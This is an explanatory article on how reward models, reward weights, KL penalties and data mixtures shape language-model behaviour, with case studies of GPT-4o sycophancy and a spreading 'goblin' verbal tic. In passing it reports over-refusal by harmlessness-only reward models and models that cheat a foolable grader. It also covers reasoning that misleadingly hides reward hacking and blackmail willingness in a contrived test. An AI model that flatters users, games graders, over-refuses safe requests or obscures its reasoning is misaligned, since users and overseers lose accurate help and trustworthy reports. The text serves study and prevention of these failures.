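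Averaging reward models can't remove an error they all share. In the preference data for the chat task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained a list. After training, three of the five policies trained on single reward models used lists in about half of their replies, as did the policy trained on the average. On the summarization task, summaries roughly doubled in length with both single models and the average.

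### One mixed reward model or two weighted ones

A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless can train one reward model on both kinds of comparison, or train two and give each a reward weight. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied the internals of reward models trained on both. They trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's preference data, using six base models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three kinds of training data (helpfulness, harmlessness or both) and three seeds for each combination. The table shows how often the reward models scored the appropriate response higher.

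| Request | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, should refuse | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive, should refuse | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness models favored refusing almost everything, including safe requests, and the helpfulness models favored answering almost everything. The mixed models could distinguish safe requests from dangerous ones to some extent, but still favored the wrong response to most of the dangerous ones.

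Tanwar and Atanasova measure the loss with retention, the share of comparisons the mixed model got right out of those that at least one single-goal model got right. Retention averaged 57% in tests of helpfulness and 62% in tests of harmlessness. These figures exaggerate the damage because a model that always refuses and another that always answers will, between them, get every refusal question right, although neither can judge when to refuse. A mixed model that guessed at random between two responses would retain 50%.

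The loss may also shrink as reward models grow. With SmolLM2 base models, the mixed reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data was about 6 points below the average of the two single-goal models at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The three GPT-2 models showed no such trend, but Bai and colleagues also found that combining the two goals harmed larger reward models less. The conflict may therefore be mild at the sizes that large developers use.

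To find the source of the conflict, the researchers identified the neurons most active for each goal. About half of these neurons were common to both goals, compared with 30% in a random baseline. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

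They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed model and recorded whether the two copies moved its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tests the average was −0.50, against +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two goals seem to compete for the same neurons there. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, which is close to no pattern.

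For small reward models, these results favor training two and weighting them, since each keeps what it learned and the developer can adjust the balance without retraining either. But if one model nearly always favors refusing and the other nearly always favors answering, a weighted sum works only if the sizes of their preferences help distinguish requests that should be refused from those that should be answered. Suppose the harmlessness model scores a refusal 3 points above an answer on a dangerous request, and 1 point above on a safe request that sounds dangerous. The helpfulness model scores the answer 2 points higher in both cases. If the weights add up to 1, refusing wins on the dangerous request when the harmlessness weight is above 0.40, and on the safe request when it is above 0.67. Any weight between those values handles both requests correctly. If the harmlessness model instead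 favored refusal by 2 points on both requests, both would switch from answer to refusal at 0.50, so no weight would handle both correctly.

A developer can measure these leads on a few hundred labeled prompts before any reinforcement learning. A narrow range of workable weights suggests that the trained policy will be sensitive to the weight.

The balance in a mixed reward model depends on its training data, so changing the balance requires training a new reward model, which adds variation from the new seed. Across three seeds, the mixed reward models built on GPT-2 Large favored refusing offensive requests 84% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The harmlessness models built on the same base model favored refusal 100% of the time with every seed, though scores at 100% cannot vary upward.

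Replacing two reward models with a mixed one can also weaken the training signal. Even when the mixed models ranked responses correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-goal models. With PPO and an unchanged β, the policy will therefore move less. Tanwar and Atanasova trained no policies, so how much these effects change a finished chat model is untested.

### Changing the proportions of prompts

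Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDoMoDo*, made much larger changes to the training data than removing 200 prompts. They used rewards from automatic checks to train a 2-billion-parameter model for images and text on five datasets, which covered object recognition, finding described objects, geometry, spatial reasoning and science questions. They began with equal shares of all five and then left out one at a time.

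Leaving out the science questions lowered scores on science and also on reading charts, which none of the five datasets covered directly. Its effects on other tests were mixed, and leaving out some datasets improved some scores. Removing a dataset that seems unrelated to refusals could similarly affect refusals.

Liang and colleagues also tried to predict average performance on unfamiliar tests from the shares of the five datasets. A linear formula, in which each extra percentage point of a dataset has a fixed effect, predicted poorly. A quadratic formula did better. It includes products of the shares, so the effect of adding science questions can depend on how much geometry the mixture contains. The best mixtures found this way raised accuracy on those tests by an average of 5.24% compared with equal shares.

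The evidence for the quadratic formula is weaker than the improvement suggests. The researchers split their results into training and test sets in five ways and showed the best of the five. With five datasets whose shares add to 1, the formula has 15 free coefficients, so fitting it takes at least 15 trained models. Training also stopped whenever one dataset ran out, so some mixtures may have been trained for fewer steps than others.

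All the runs used the same random seed, but chance still affects the comparison because a new mixture produces a different sequence of prompts, and the policy's responses diverge from there. Leaving out one dataset cuts its share from 20% to zero and raises each of the others to 25%, so these experiments can't show what a shift of one or two percentage points would do. Xu cites the experiments as support for the theory but calls them only suggestive because nobody knows how large a change in reward they represent.

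### How to test a swap

Suppose a developer retrains the safety reward model on extra data and trains one new policy with it. Any difference from the old policy could come from the extra data, the reward model's new seed or the policy's new seed. To separate these effects, the developer first retrains the current reward model several times on its original data with different seeds, then trains several policies with each copy.

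With four copies and three policies per copy, the results might look like this. The average over-refusal rates for the four copies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and policies trained with the same copy have a standard deviation of 2 points. Policy seeds alone would give the averages a variance of 2²/3, or about 1.3, so the reward-model seed contributes a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3^2-\frac{2^2}{3}}\approx 2.8\text{ points}.$$

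Training more policies with the same four copies can't average out the variation between copies. Once the developer knows roughly how much variation comes from each source, it is more efficient to train a new copy of the reward model for every policy. In this example, with twelve policies, using twelve copies instead of four reduces the standard error of the average over-refusal rate from 1.5 points to about 1.0. The extra copies are usually practical because training a reward model tends to take much less compute than a reinforcement learning run.

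The developer then does the same with the edited reward model and compares the two sets of policies. With four copies of each version and the same spread, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so only a difference of about 5 points or more could be distinguished from chance.

Everything else has to stay fixed, including the starting checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model that were trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards but ended up with different results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that one reward model can be a better teacher than another for some starting policies and a worse one for others, even if all the policies begin with the same true average reward. Training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the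 responses that a policy is likely to write, and different policies write different responses. High benchmark accuracy therefore isn't enough to approve a new reward model, and a swap that was harmless for one base model needs to be tested again on the next.

The new reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt should also have the same spread as the old model's. Otherwise the swap also changes the reward's effective weight, and the developer can't tell whether the policy changed because the new model ranks responses differently or only because the spread of its scores is different.

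Removing borderline prompts needs a different control, because removing any 200 prompts changes the order and grouping of the rest. The developer can train several policies without the borderline prompts and several others without 200 randomly chosen safety prompts, with a new random selection each time. If the random removals shift the benchmarks just as much, the borderline prompts had no special influence. If only removing the borderline prompts shifts the benchmarks, the developer has reason to label those prompts more carefully before discarding them, since the finished model's behavior is least settled on them.

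Retraining a reward model with new seeds reveals only the errors that differ between copies. The copies may all reward lists, length or needless refusals in the same way, in which case the resulting policies will share the flaw and comparing them won't reveal it. A developer can catch some of these cases by comparing simple features of the policy's responses, such as length and refusal rate, with those of the preferred responses in the training data.

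## Testing changes together and beyond their intended setting

Most of the tests so far change one part of a recipe and measure the behavior the developer expects it to affect. Real updates often combine several changes, and a reward can alter behavior in conversations where the developer never applied it. OpenAI has described both kinds of failure. In April 2025, a GPT-4o update that combined several changes made the model flatter users. A year later, the company traced a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward, and the habit had spread to conversations where that reward was not applied.

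### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback showed that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

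OpenAI often updated GPT-4o by testing many small training changes independently and then combining them into a single model. One update that made the model more sycophantic was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

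A developer can weaken a reward without changing its weight by adding other rewards. Suppose an update adds two rewards to a recipe that had one, each with half the original's weight. If all three are uncorrelated and have equal standard deviations before weighting, the original reward's share of the total variance falls from 100% to 80% after one addition and to 67% after both. Under an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, as GRPO does, the original reward's contribution to each response's advantage is 11% smaller after one addition and 18% smaller after both.

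Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The release process had no sycophancy evaluation, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model based on the user results and later called this the wrong decision.

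The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to flatter people to please raters would also do well on the test.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part." It published no reward weights, no sycophancy rates, and no results from models trained with only some of the changes. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

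So the case doesn't establish that the changes interacted. Each may have raised sycophancy by a few points without anyone noticing, because no release test measured it, and the final model's behavior may have been just the sum of those increases. To tell whether the changes interacted or simply added up, OpenAI would have needed to train models with different combinations of them and measure sycophancy in each.

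### Training every combination

A factorial design trains models at every combination of the settings under test. Two changes, each present or absent, give four combinations. In an invented example, a developer adds a new batch of training data and a reward based on user ratings, then measures how often the model endorses a user's mistake.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| **No ratings reward** | 5% | 7% |
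| **Ratings reward** | 6% | 18% |

The ratings reward raises sycophancy by 1 point with the old data and by 11 points with the new data. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 10 points. (Software for experimental design often reports half this figure, so the definition is worth checking.) Adding the separate effects predicts 8% sycophancy with both changes. Adding them on the log-odds scale, which accounts for the compression of percentages near zero, predicts only 8.4%.

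Two changes can interact this strongly without being specially related. For example, the reference model might flatter half the time on some prompt, with a KL coefficient β of 0.01 and an honest reply earning 0.10 more total reward than a flattering one. The optimal policy then almost never flatters. If each change cuts the honest reply's lead by 0.06, the policy flatters 1.8% of the time after either change alone and 88% of the time after both. The effects on reward add up. The first change uses up most of the safety margin while raising flattery only to 1.8%, and the second carries the prompt past its threshold.

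Interactions are harder to measure than separate effects. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the developer trains $n$ models at each of the four combinations, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the average effect of one change and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. With a standard deviation of 3 points, training 12 models, three per combination, gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction by the usual approximation. It takes about 48 models to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point interaction.

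The design is efficient for estimating the separate effects, though, because every run counts toward both. With 12 runs, six have the ratings reward and six don't, and the same 12 also split evenly between old and new data. But when the two changes interact, the average effect can mislead. In the example, the ratings reward has an average effect of 6 points, which is wrong for developers whether they keep the old data or adopt the new. Results should therefore include the rates for all four combinations of reward and data.

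A developer who can train only a few models learns more by removing changes from the release candidate than by adding them to the old model. Adding either change to the old model raises sycophancy by a point or two, which looks harmless. Removing either from the release candidate lowers it from 18% to 7% or 6%. Both approaches take one extra setting per change, but only removal measures what each change does in the model that people will use. The developer also learns that dropping either change would fix most of the problem, and so can keep the more valuable one.

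### Screening many settings

With two values per setting, a full factorial design doubles in size with each added setting, from 128 combinations for seven settings to 1,024 for ten. A screening design uses only a fraction of these combinations as training runs. They are chosen so that each setting has its new value in half of the runs and its old value in the other half, and within each half, every other setting is also split evenly between its two values.

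The smallest useful version covers three settings in four runs. In this example, the third setting is a lower β, which has no effect on sycophancy. The rates for the other two are the same as before.

| Ratings reward | New data | Lower β | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 5% |
| Yes | No | No | 6% |
| No | Yes | No | 7% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |

The two runs with a lower β average 11.5%, and the other two average 6.5%. Lowering β has no effect on sycophancy, but a developer would conclude from these runs that it raises sycophancy by 5 points. β is lower exactly when the other two changes are both present or both absent, so its effect can't be separated from their interaction, a problem called confounding. The four missing combinations give an estimate of minus 5 points for β, and the two estimates average to zero.

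Larger screening designs also save runs by assuming that interactions are small, which is a poor starting assumption when the concern is that changes interact. Eight runs can cover up to seven settings, and a Plackett–Burman design covers up to eleven in twelve runs. Repeating the eight-run design with every value reversed, for 16 runs in total, separates the seven individual effects from all pairwise interactions. The 21 pairwise interactions remain mixed in groups of three, so a large result would narrow the search to three pairs. With only five settings, 16 runs can separate all five individual effects and all ten pairwise interactions, if interactions among three or more settings are negligible.

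Screening still has an advantage over testing one change at a time. Adding the ratings reward alone to the old recipe would show an effect of 1 point, whereas in screening its average effect of 6 points would stand out, because half of the runs with that reward also have the new data. The developer can then run a full factorial on the two or three settings with the largest effects, repeating each combination.

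However, some interactions make a factor's effects cancel out in the average. In the earlier refusal example, lowering β made refusals more common at safety weights above 0.50 and less common at weights below it. A screening design with one weight on each side of 0.50 would show almost no average effect of β. A reward weight and β should therefore get their own two-by-two test even if neither stands out in screening.

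Testing only two values per setting also misses thresholds between them. Training a few models with every numerical setting halfway between its old and new values can help detect these. In the two-change example, this means using half of the new data and half of the weight on the ratings reward. If the effects are linear, with or without an interaction, the result should match the average of the four corners, which is 9%. A result of 5% would suggest that most of the increase comes in the second half of the change, and that a smaller version of the update might be safe.

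None of this would have caught the GPT-4o problem without a measure of sycophancy. Each model in a design should therefore take a broad set of behavioral tests, including tests of behaviors that no change targets, since testing takes far less compute than training. Even two measures of the same problem can disagree. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. According to the company's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking terms became 61% less frequent while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common.

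Measuring more behaviors also produces more false alarms. With 40 behaviors and a 5% false-positive rate for each, about two will appear to shift by chance even if none of them did. The developer can check any apparent shifts in new runs before treating them as real.

### A reward for a nerdy style

A list of behavioral tests can only cover habits that someone thought to include, and few people would have thought to check how often a model mentions goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly used creatures in metaphors, beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company examined its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" to be included. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" had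 risen by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy," called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin," or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

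The prompt alone might explain some of this, since it asked the model to be playful. But OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward that encouraged the Nerdy style. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the Nerdy reward favored the responses with those words. That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how strongly the reward favored them, and OpenAI didn't publish the reward's weight.

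The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training made creature words more common with that prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The words could still remain heavily concentrated in the Nerdy personality. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both rates would triple, but mentions would still be 100 times as common with the prompt.

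OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but the company doesn't report a control run without the Nerdy reward, and some other part of training could have made the words more common in both settings. To separate the two explanations, a developer can train one model with the reward and one without, then compare their responses to prompts that don't mention the style.

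### How reused responses keep a habit alive

Later training can also spread a habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarding a playful style makes a tic more common, because some of the rewarded responses contain it. Developers then use some of the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model even more likely to produce the tic. The company found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

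The KL penalty doesn't break this loop, because it measures distance from a reference model that may already have the habit. Suppose goblin responses get 0.05 more reward than other responses and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then raises their odds by a factor of about 1.65. If the next reference model is trained on that policy's responses and matches its behavior, three such rounds multiply the odds by about 4.5. Removing the reward difference after that stops the growth but doesn't reverse it, because the optimal policy then keeps the reference model's rate of goblin responses.

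OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

Filtering training data may not be enough to remove traits less obvious than a single word. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report informal experiments at Google DeepMind on traits that models pick up from another model's responses, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher model's responses with a different model's removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts from the training data did not. They don't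 know which features of the remaining data carried the traits. A developer therefore has to test the retrained model after filtering instead of counting the examples removed.

### Traits that rise with the reward

The creature words fit the covariance formula, in which a behavior grows if responses that show it tend to earn more reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version for a single training update. If $s$ scores a trait in each response, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before, the average trait changes by

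$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy. They trained models with 0.5 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and trained three models at each level. They then gave the models 512 questions with wrong suggestions and measured how much the answers changed when the suggestion did.

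Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time went on to follow almost every wrong suggestion. The effect was close to zero when training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, and in a control with no suggestions. The example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Above 25%, copying the user becomes a useful shortcut for a small model that is bad at arithmetic.

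The reward was the same in every run, and it correctly scored what the researchers cared about. Only the training prompts differed, yet sycophancy went from almost absent to almost universal between 25% and 50%. No runs tested the levels in between, so the change could be a sharp threshold or a steep slope. A larger model that could solve the problems without help would benefit less from copying and might react differently.

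At the end of training, the equation's estimate of the change in sycophancy was off by an average of 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion fully determines the answer. But the equation needs the model from after each update, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training. If OpenAI had recorded the frequency of unusual words alongside the Nerdy reward, it might have noticed the goblins during training.

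### Testing where the reward never applied

To test whether a behavior spreads, a developer trains models with a reward in one setting and measures the behavior in many others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a similar test with an artificial habit of using the word "goblin". They fine-tuned models on responses that always included the word, with the same system prompt on every example, and then tested them with other system prompts. The full study covered 15 training prompts, four behaviors (goblins, short reasoning, sycophancy and reward hacking) and two base models, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. The models were trained on example responses instead of a reward, so the results may not fully carry over to reinforcement learning.

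How far a habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" appeared almost everywhere, while habits learned under some more distinctive prompts were mostly confined to those prompts. Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with having no system prompt. Habits spread less when they were learned under prompts that caused larger changes, with average correlations of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger one. The researchers regard this measure as a way to rank prompts by risk, not to predict how far a habit will spread.

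By that reasoning, a distinctive prompt like Nerdy should have limited the spread of goblin mentions more than a generic one would. Earlier training may help explain why it didn't. When the researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then trained it on sycophancy under other prompts, the gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the rest shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. The two stages taught unrelated behaviors, but the first changed how far the second spread. A developer should therefore test for spread on the checkpoint that will receive the new reward, because a clean base model could give a falsely reassuring result.

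The wording of the prompt can also have surprising effects. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors, in the hope that they would also admit to hidden objectives. The training carried over less when a system prompt told the models to admit factual errors, and more when it described a broadly honest character. Telling them to do the opposite of the training examples had only a small effect.

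Zhao and colleagues also tried to contain the spread by adding a KL penalty on responses to ordinary prompts without a system prompt. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins after training with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

| Model | Penalty | Training prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | KL without system prompt | 61.0% | 4.5% |
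| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL without system prompt | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The KL penalty reduced the habit's spread to prompts the penalty never covered, and the models still learned the habit where intended. Where a developer applies the penalty can therefore matter as much as its coefficient.

A separate experiment used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader the model could fool. Without a penalty, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. An ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 eliminated the cheating but also most of the gain in accuracy. The penalty without a system prompt cut cheating to at most 0.2% and kept accuracy at 44.2% under the training prompt, compared with 45.4% for the unpenalized model and 38.0% before training. Accuracy varied by several points between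 runs, so the ranking of the methods on accuracy is uncertain.

This version suppressed the cheating even under the training prompt, where the reward favored it. That is desirable when the behavior is cheating, but it doesn't show whether the same penalty would let a developer reward a playful style in one personality and keep it out of the others.

A KL penalty can also change how a problem appears. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to exploit their training tasks. This led to severe misbehavior on some misalignment tests and little on others. Models trained with a KL penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning misleadingly described real attempts to solve the problem. A developer who read the reasoning to check whether misbehavior had spread beyond the training tasks would have missed it.

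### Choosing settings, controls and baselines

For a reward like the Nerdy one, the developer should test at least the rewarded prompt, no system prompt, the other personalities, and products with their own instructions, such as a coding agent. The developer should also test near-copies of the rewarded prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to tie bad behavior to a special token in the system prompt, but it reports that ordinary English synonyms for the token often still triggered the behavior, as did prompts that negated the original instruction. For a personality, the equivalent would be a prompt that asks the model not to be nerdy, or a user who writes playfully.

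The comparison also needs a control, because any further training can shift a model's character. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one 9-billion-parameter model on data designed to teach no particular trait shifted the measured traits about half as much as training on a different trait typically did. If a developer compares a newly trained model only with its starting point, some of the apparent spread may not come from the reward. The better comparison is with a model that received the same amount of training on similar prompts without the reward under test.

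It is hard to predict reliably which behaviors will shift. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, megasilverfist (2026) describes a contest to forecast how training on each of 24 traits would change the others. The best entry's rank correlation with the results was 0.36 or 0.28, depending on how the organizers scored its blank answers, and the highest achievable score was about 0.85. Such forecasts can help developers choose additional tests, but they are too unreliable to justify dropping any.

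Detecting a change in a rare habit requires a large sample. If a word appears in 0.01% of responses without the rewarded prompt, 10,000 responses will contain about one instance, and tripling the rate would raise the expected number to three. With 200,000 responses, the expected numbers are 20 and 60, which are easy to tell apart. Counting words takes little compute, so the developer can compare the frequency of every word between two models and read examples of the ones that rose most, which can reveal a tic that nobody thought to look for.

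A model can use a word more often without having a verbal tic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the conversation needs, and recommends comparison with human writing for similar purposes and audiences. A model that helps more people with fantasy games, for example, will mention more goblins for good reason. Giving both models the same prompts rules out that explanation, and reading a sample of the responses can show whether the word is relevant where it appears.

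## Estimating the effect of new settings without full retraining

Most of the tests so far involve training several models at each setting, which developers often can't afford for a large model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that repeating DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. A developer can instead estimate the effect of a new β or reward weight from existing models and responses, or from smaller models. These estimates take far less computing, but they can miss the sharp changes that a developer most needs to find.

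### Mixing the predictions of two models

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to imitate training at a different β with only the reference model and one trained policy. Under the optimal-policy formula, the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response is exp(reward/β), apart from a constant for the prompt. Raising this ratio to the power λ therefore has the same effect as dividing β by λ:

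$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the trained policy, and setting it to 2 approximates training at half the original β. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 10% of the time and the trained policy refuses it 50% of the time. Training has then multiplied the odds of refusal by nine. The refusal rate is 55% at λ = 1.1, which corresponds to lowering β by 9%, and 90% at λ = 2.

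To generate text this way, the developer runs both models and takes their logits, the raw scores each gives every possible next token. The developer then adds λ times the policy's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, converts the sum to probabilities, samples a token and repeats. This doesn't require the reward model, but running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

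The formula applies to whole responses. Mixing token by token only approximates it, because this ignores how a change in β would affect the value of what follows each token. Suppose half of the reference model's responses to a prompt open with "Yes" and half with "That," and one in ten of the "That" responses is a refusal. Training multiplies the relative probability of refusals by 10 and of "Yes" responses by 1.9, and doesn't change that of the other responses. The trained policy still uses each opening half the time, but it refuses 26% of the time.

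At half the β, the exact formula gives a refusal rate of 69%, because more responses would open with "That", which can lead to the refusal. But the two models assign the same probabilities to the first word, so the mixture still uses each opening half the time and refuses only 46% of the time. This kind of error is unbounded when λ is above 1, which is one reason to trust estimates at those values less.

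### How the mixture compares with retraining

Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a policy at β = 0.1, used values of λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate β from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained the model at those β values for comparison. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitations and the retrained models had similar win rates, even at λ = 10, and in both sets of results a β below 0.1 produced better summaries.

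The imitated models matched the retrained models less closely on a second measure, which was how often each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. The two were close at small λ, but the gap widened as λ increased. A developer who looked only at win rates would have overestimated how similar the models were.

High values of λ can also make the text incoherent. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the response gave instructions. At λ = 1/6, it included a condemnation of crime but also a general overview, and at λ = 1 it contained advice against the idea. At λ = 10, the response still included a warning, but words ran together and the sentences broke down. A test that counted only refusals would have rated the model as safe at λ = 10.

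They used the same model to show how the mixture can guide retraining. Scores on MT-Bench stayed near their peak at λ = 0.5, which suggested that doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 would do little harm. They checked this estimate with a single retraining run at β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its ability in mathematics.

The approximation did poorly in a comparison on a newer model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at β = 0.01 and imitated β = 0.005 by setting λ to 2. In a separate experiment, they retrained the model at β = 0.005. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses.

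| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at β = 0.01 | 45.5% | 25.2% |
| Imitating β = 0.005 | 58.0% | 36.5% |
| Retrained at β = 0.005 | 46.7% | 26.9% |

The mixture predicted a gain of 12.5 points on Arena-Hard, but retraining produced a gain of 1.2. The gap is probably because the formula assumes training reaches its optimum. Setting λ to 2 doubles every difference in logits between the policy and the reference model, but retraining at half the β, with the same data and learning rate, may move the policy much less than twice as far from the reference model.

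The mixture cannot show the full effect of the learning rate. When Zhu, Xie and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high, halving β lowered the Arena-Hard score from 31.0% to 9.7%, whereas the same change had almost no effect at the lower rate. They ran each setting only once, but a 21-point drop is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

Estimates are more reliable when λ is between 0 and 1, at least for image generators. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Stable Diffusion XL and trained the model at six values of β. In 15 comparisons with λ between 0 and 1, a model of human preferences scored the estimated images and those from the retrained models, and the scores differed by an average of 0.00036, about a quarter of their standard deviation. When λ was above 1, the images got worse and showed artifacts that resembled reward hacking.

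These results favor training one policy at the smallest β of interest and imitating the larger values. But if training at the smallest β was unstable, some of the damage will carry over into the mixture's estimates for larger values, where real training might have gone well. Every point on the resulting curve also comes from the same training run, so even a smooth curve doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

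The method is still a quick way to find behaviors that move in different directions. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) used a single model, added a second copy of its first layer, and trained only that copy. They then mixed the logits from the model with and without the copy. As the mixing weight λ rose from 0 to 2 on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics fell steadily from 82% to 66%, while the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 56% to 61%. On Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics accuracy improved up to λ = 1 and then declined.

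Developers can also train a single model to match the mixed predictions, which avoids running two. Zhu, Xie and colleagues did this in 200 training steps, using a small reasoning model and a version of it that other researchers had trained further on mathematics. As λ rose from 0.5 to 10, average response length on a mathematics competition fell from 10,678 to 6,004 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 41% at λ = 1.5 and was 30% at λ = 10, the same as the original small model's.

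A similar formula estimates the effect of new reward weights. The developer trains one policy on each reward, multiplies each policy's logits by that reward's new weight, and adds the reference model's logits multiplied by one minus the sum of the weights. After these initial training runs, the developer can try any number of weight combinations without retraining.

### Reweighting existing responses

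If a developer has already sampled responses from a policy and saved them, a new reward weight doesn't require generating any text. Changing the total reward by Δr multiplies each response's probability under the optimal policy by exp(Δr/β), up to a constant. For $n$ saved responses to one prompt, the estimated rate of a behavior $f$ is

$$\hat f=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i)\,e^{\Delta r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\Delta r(y_i)/\beta}}.$$

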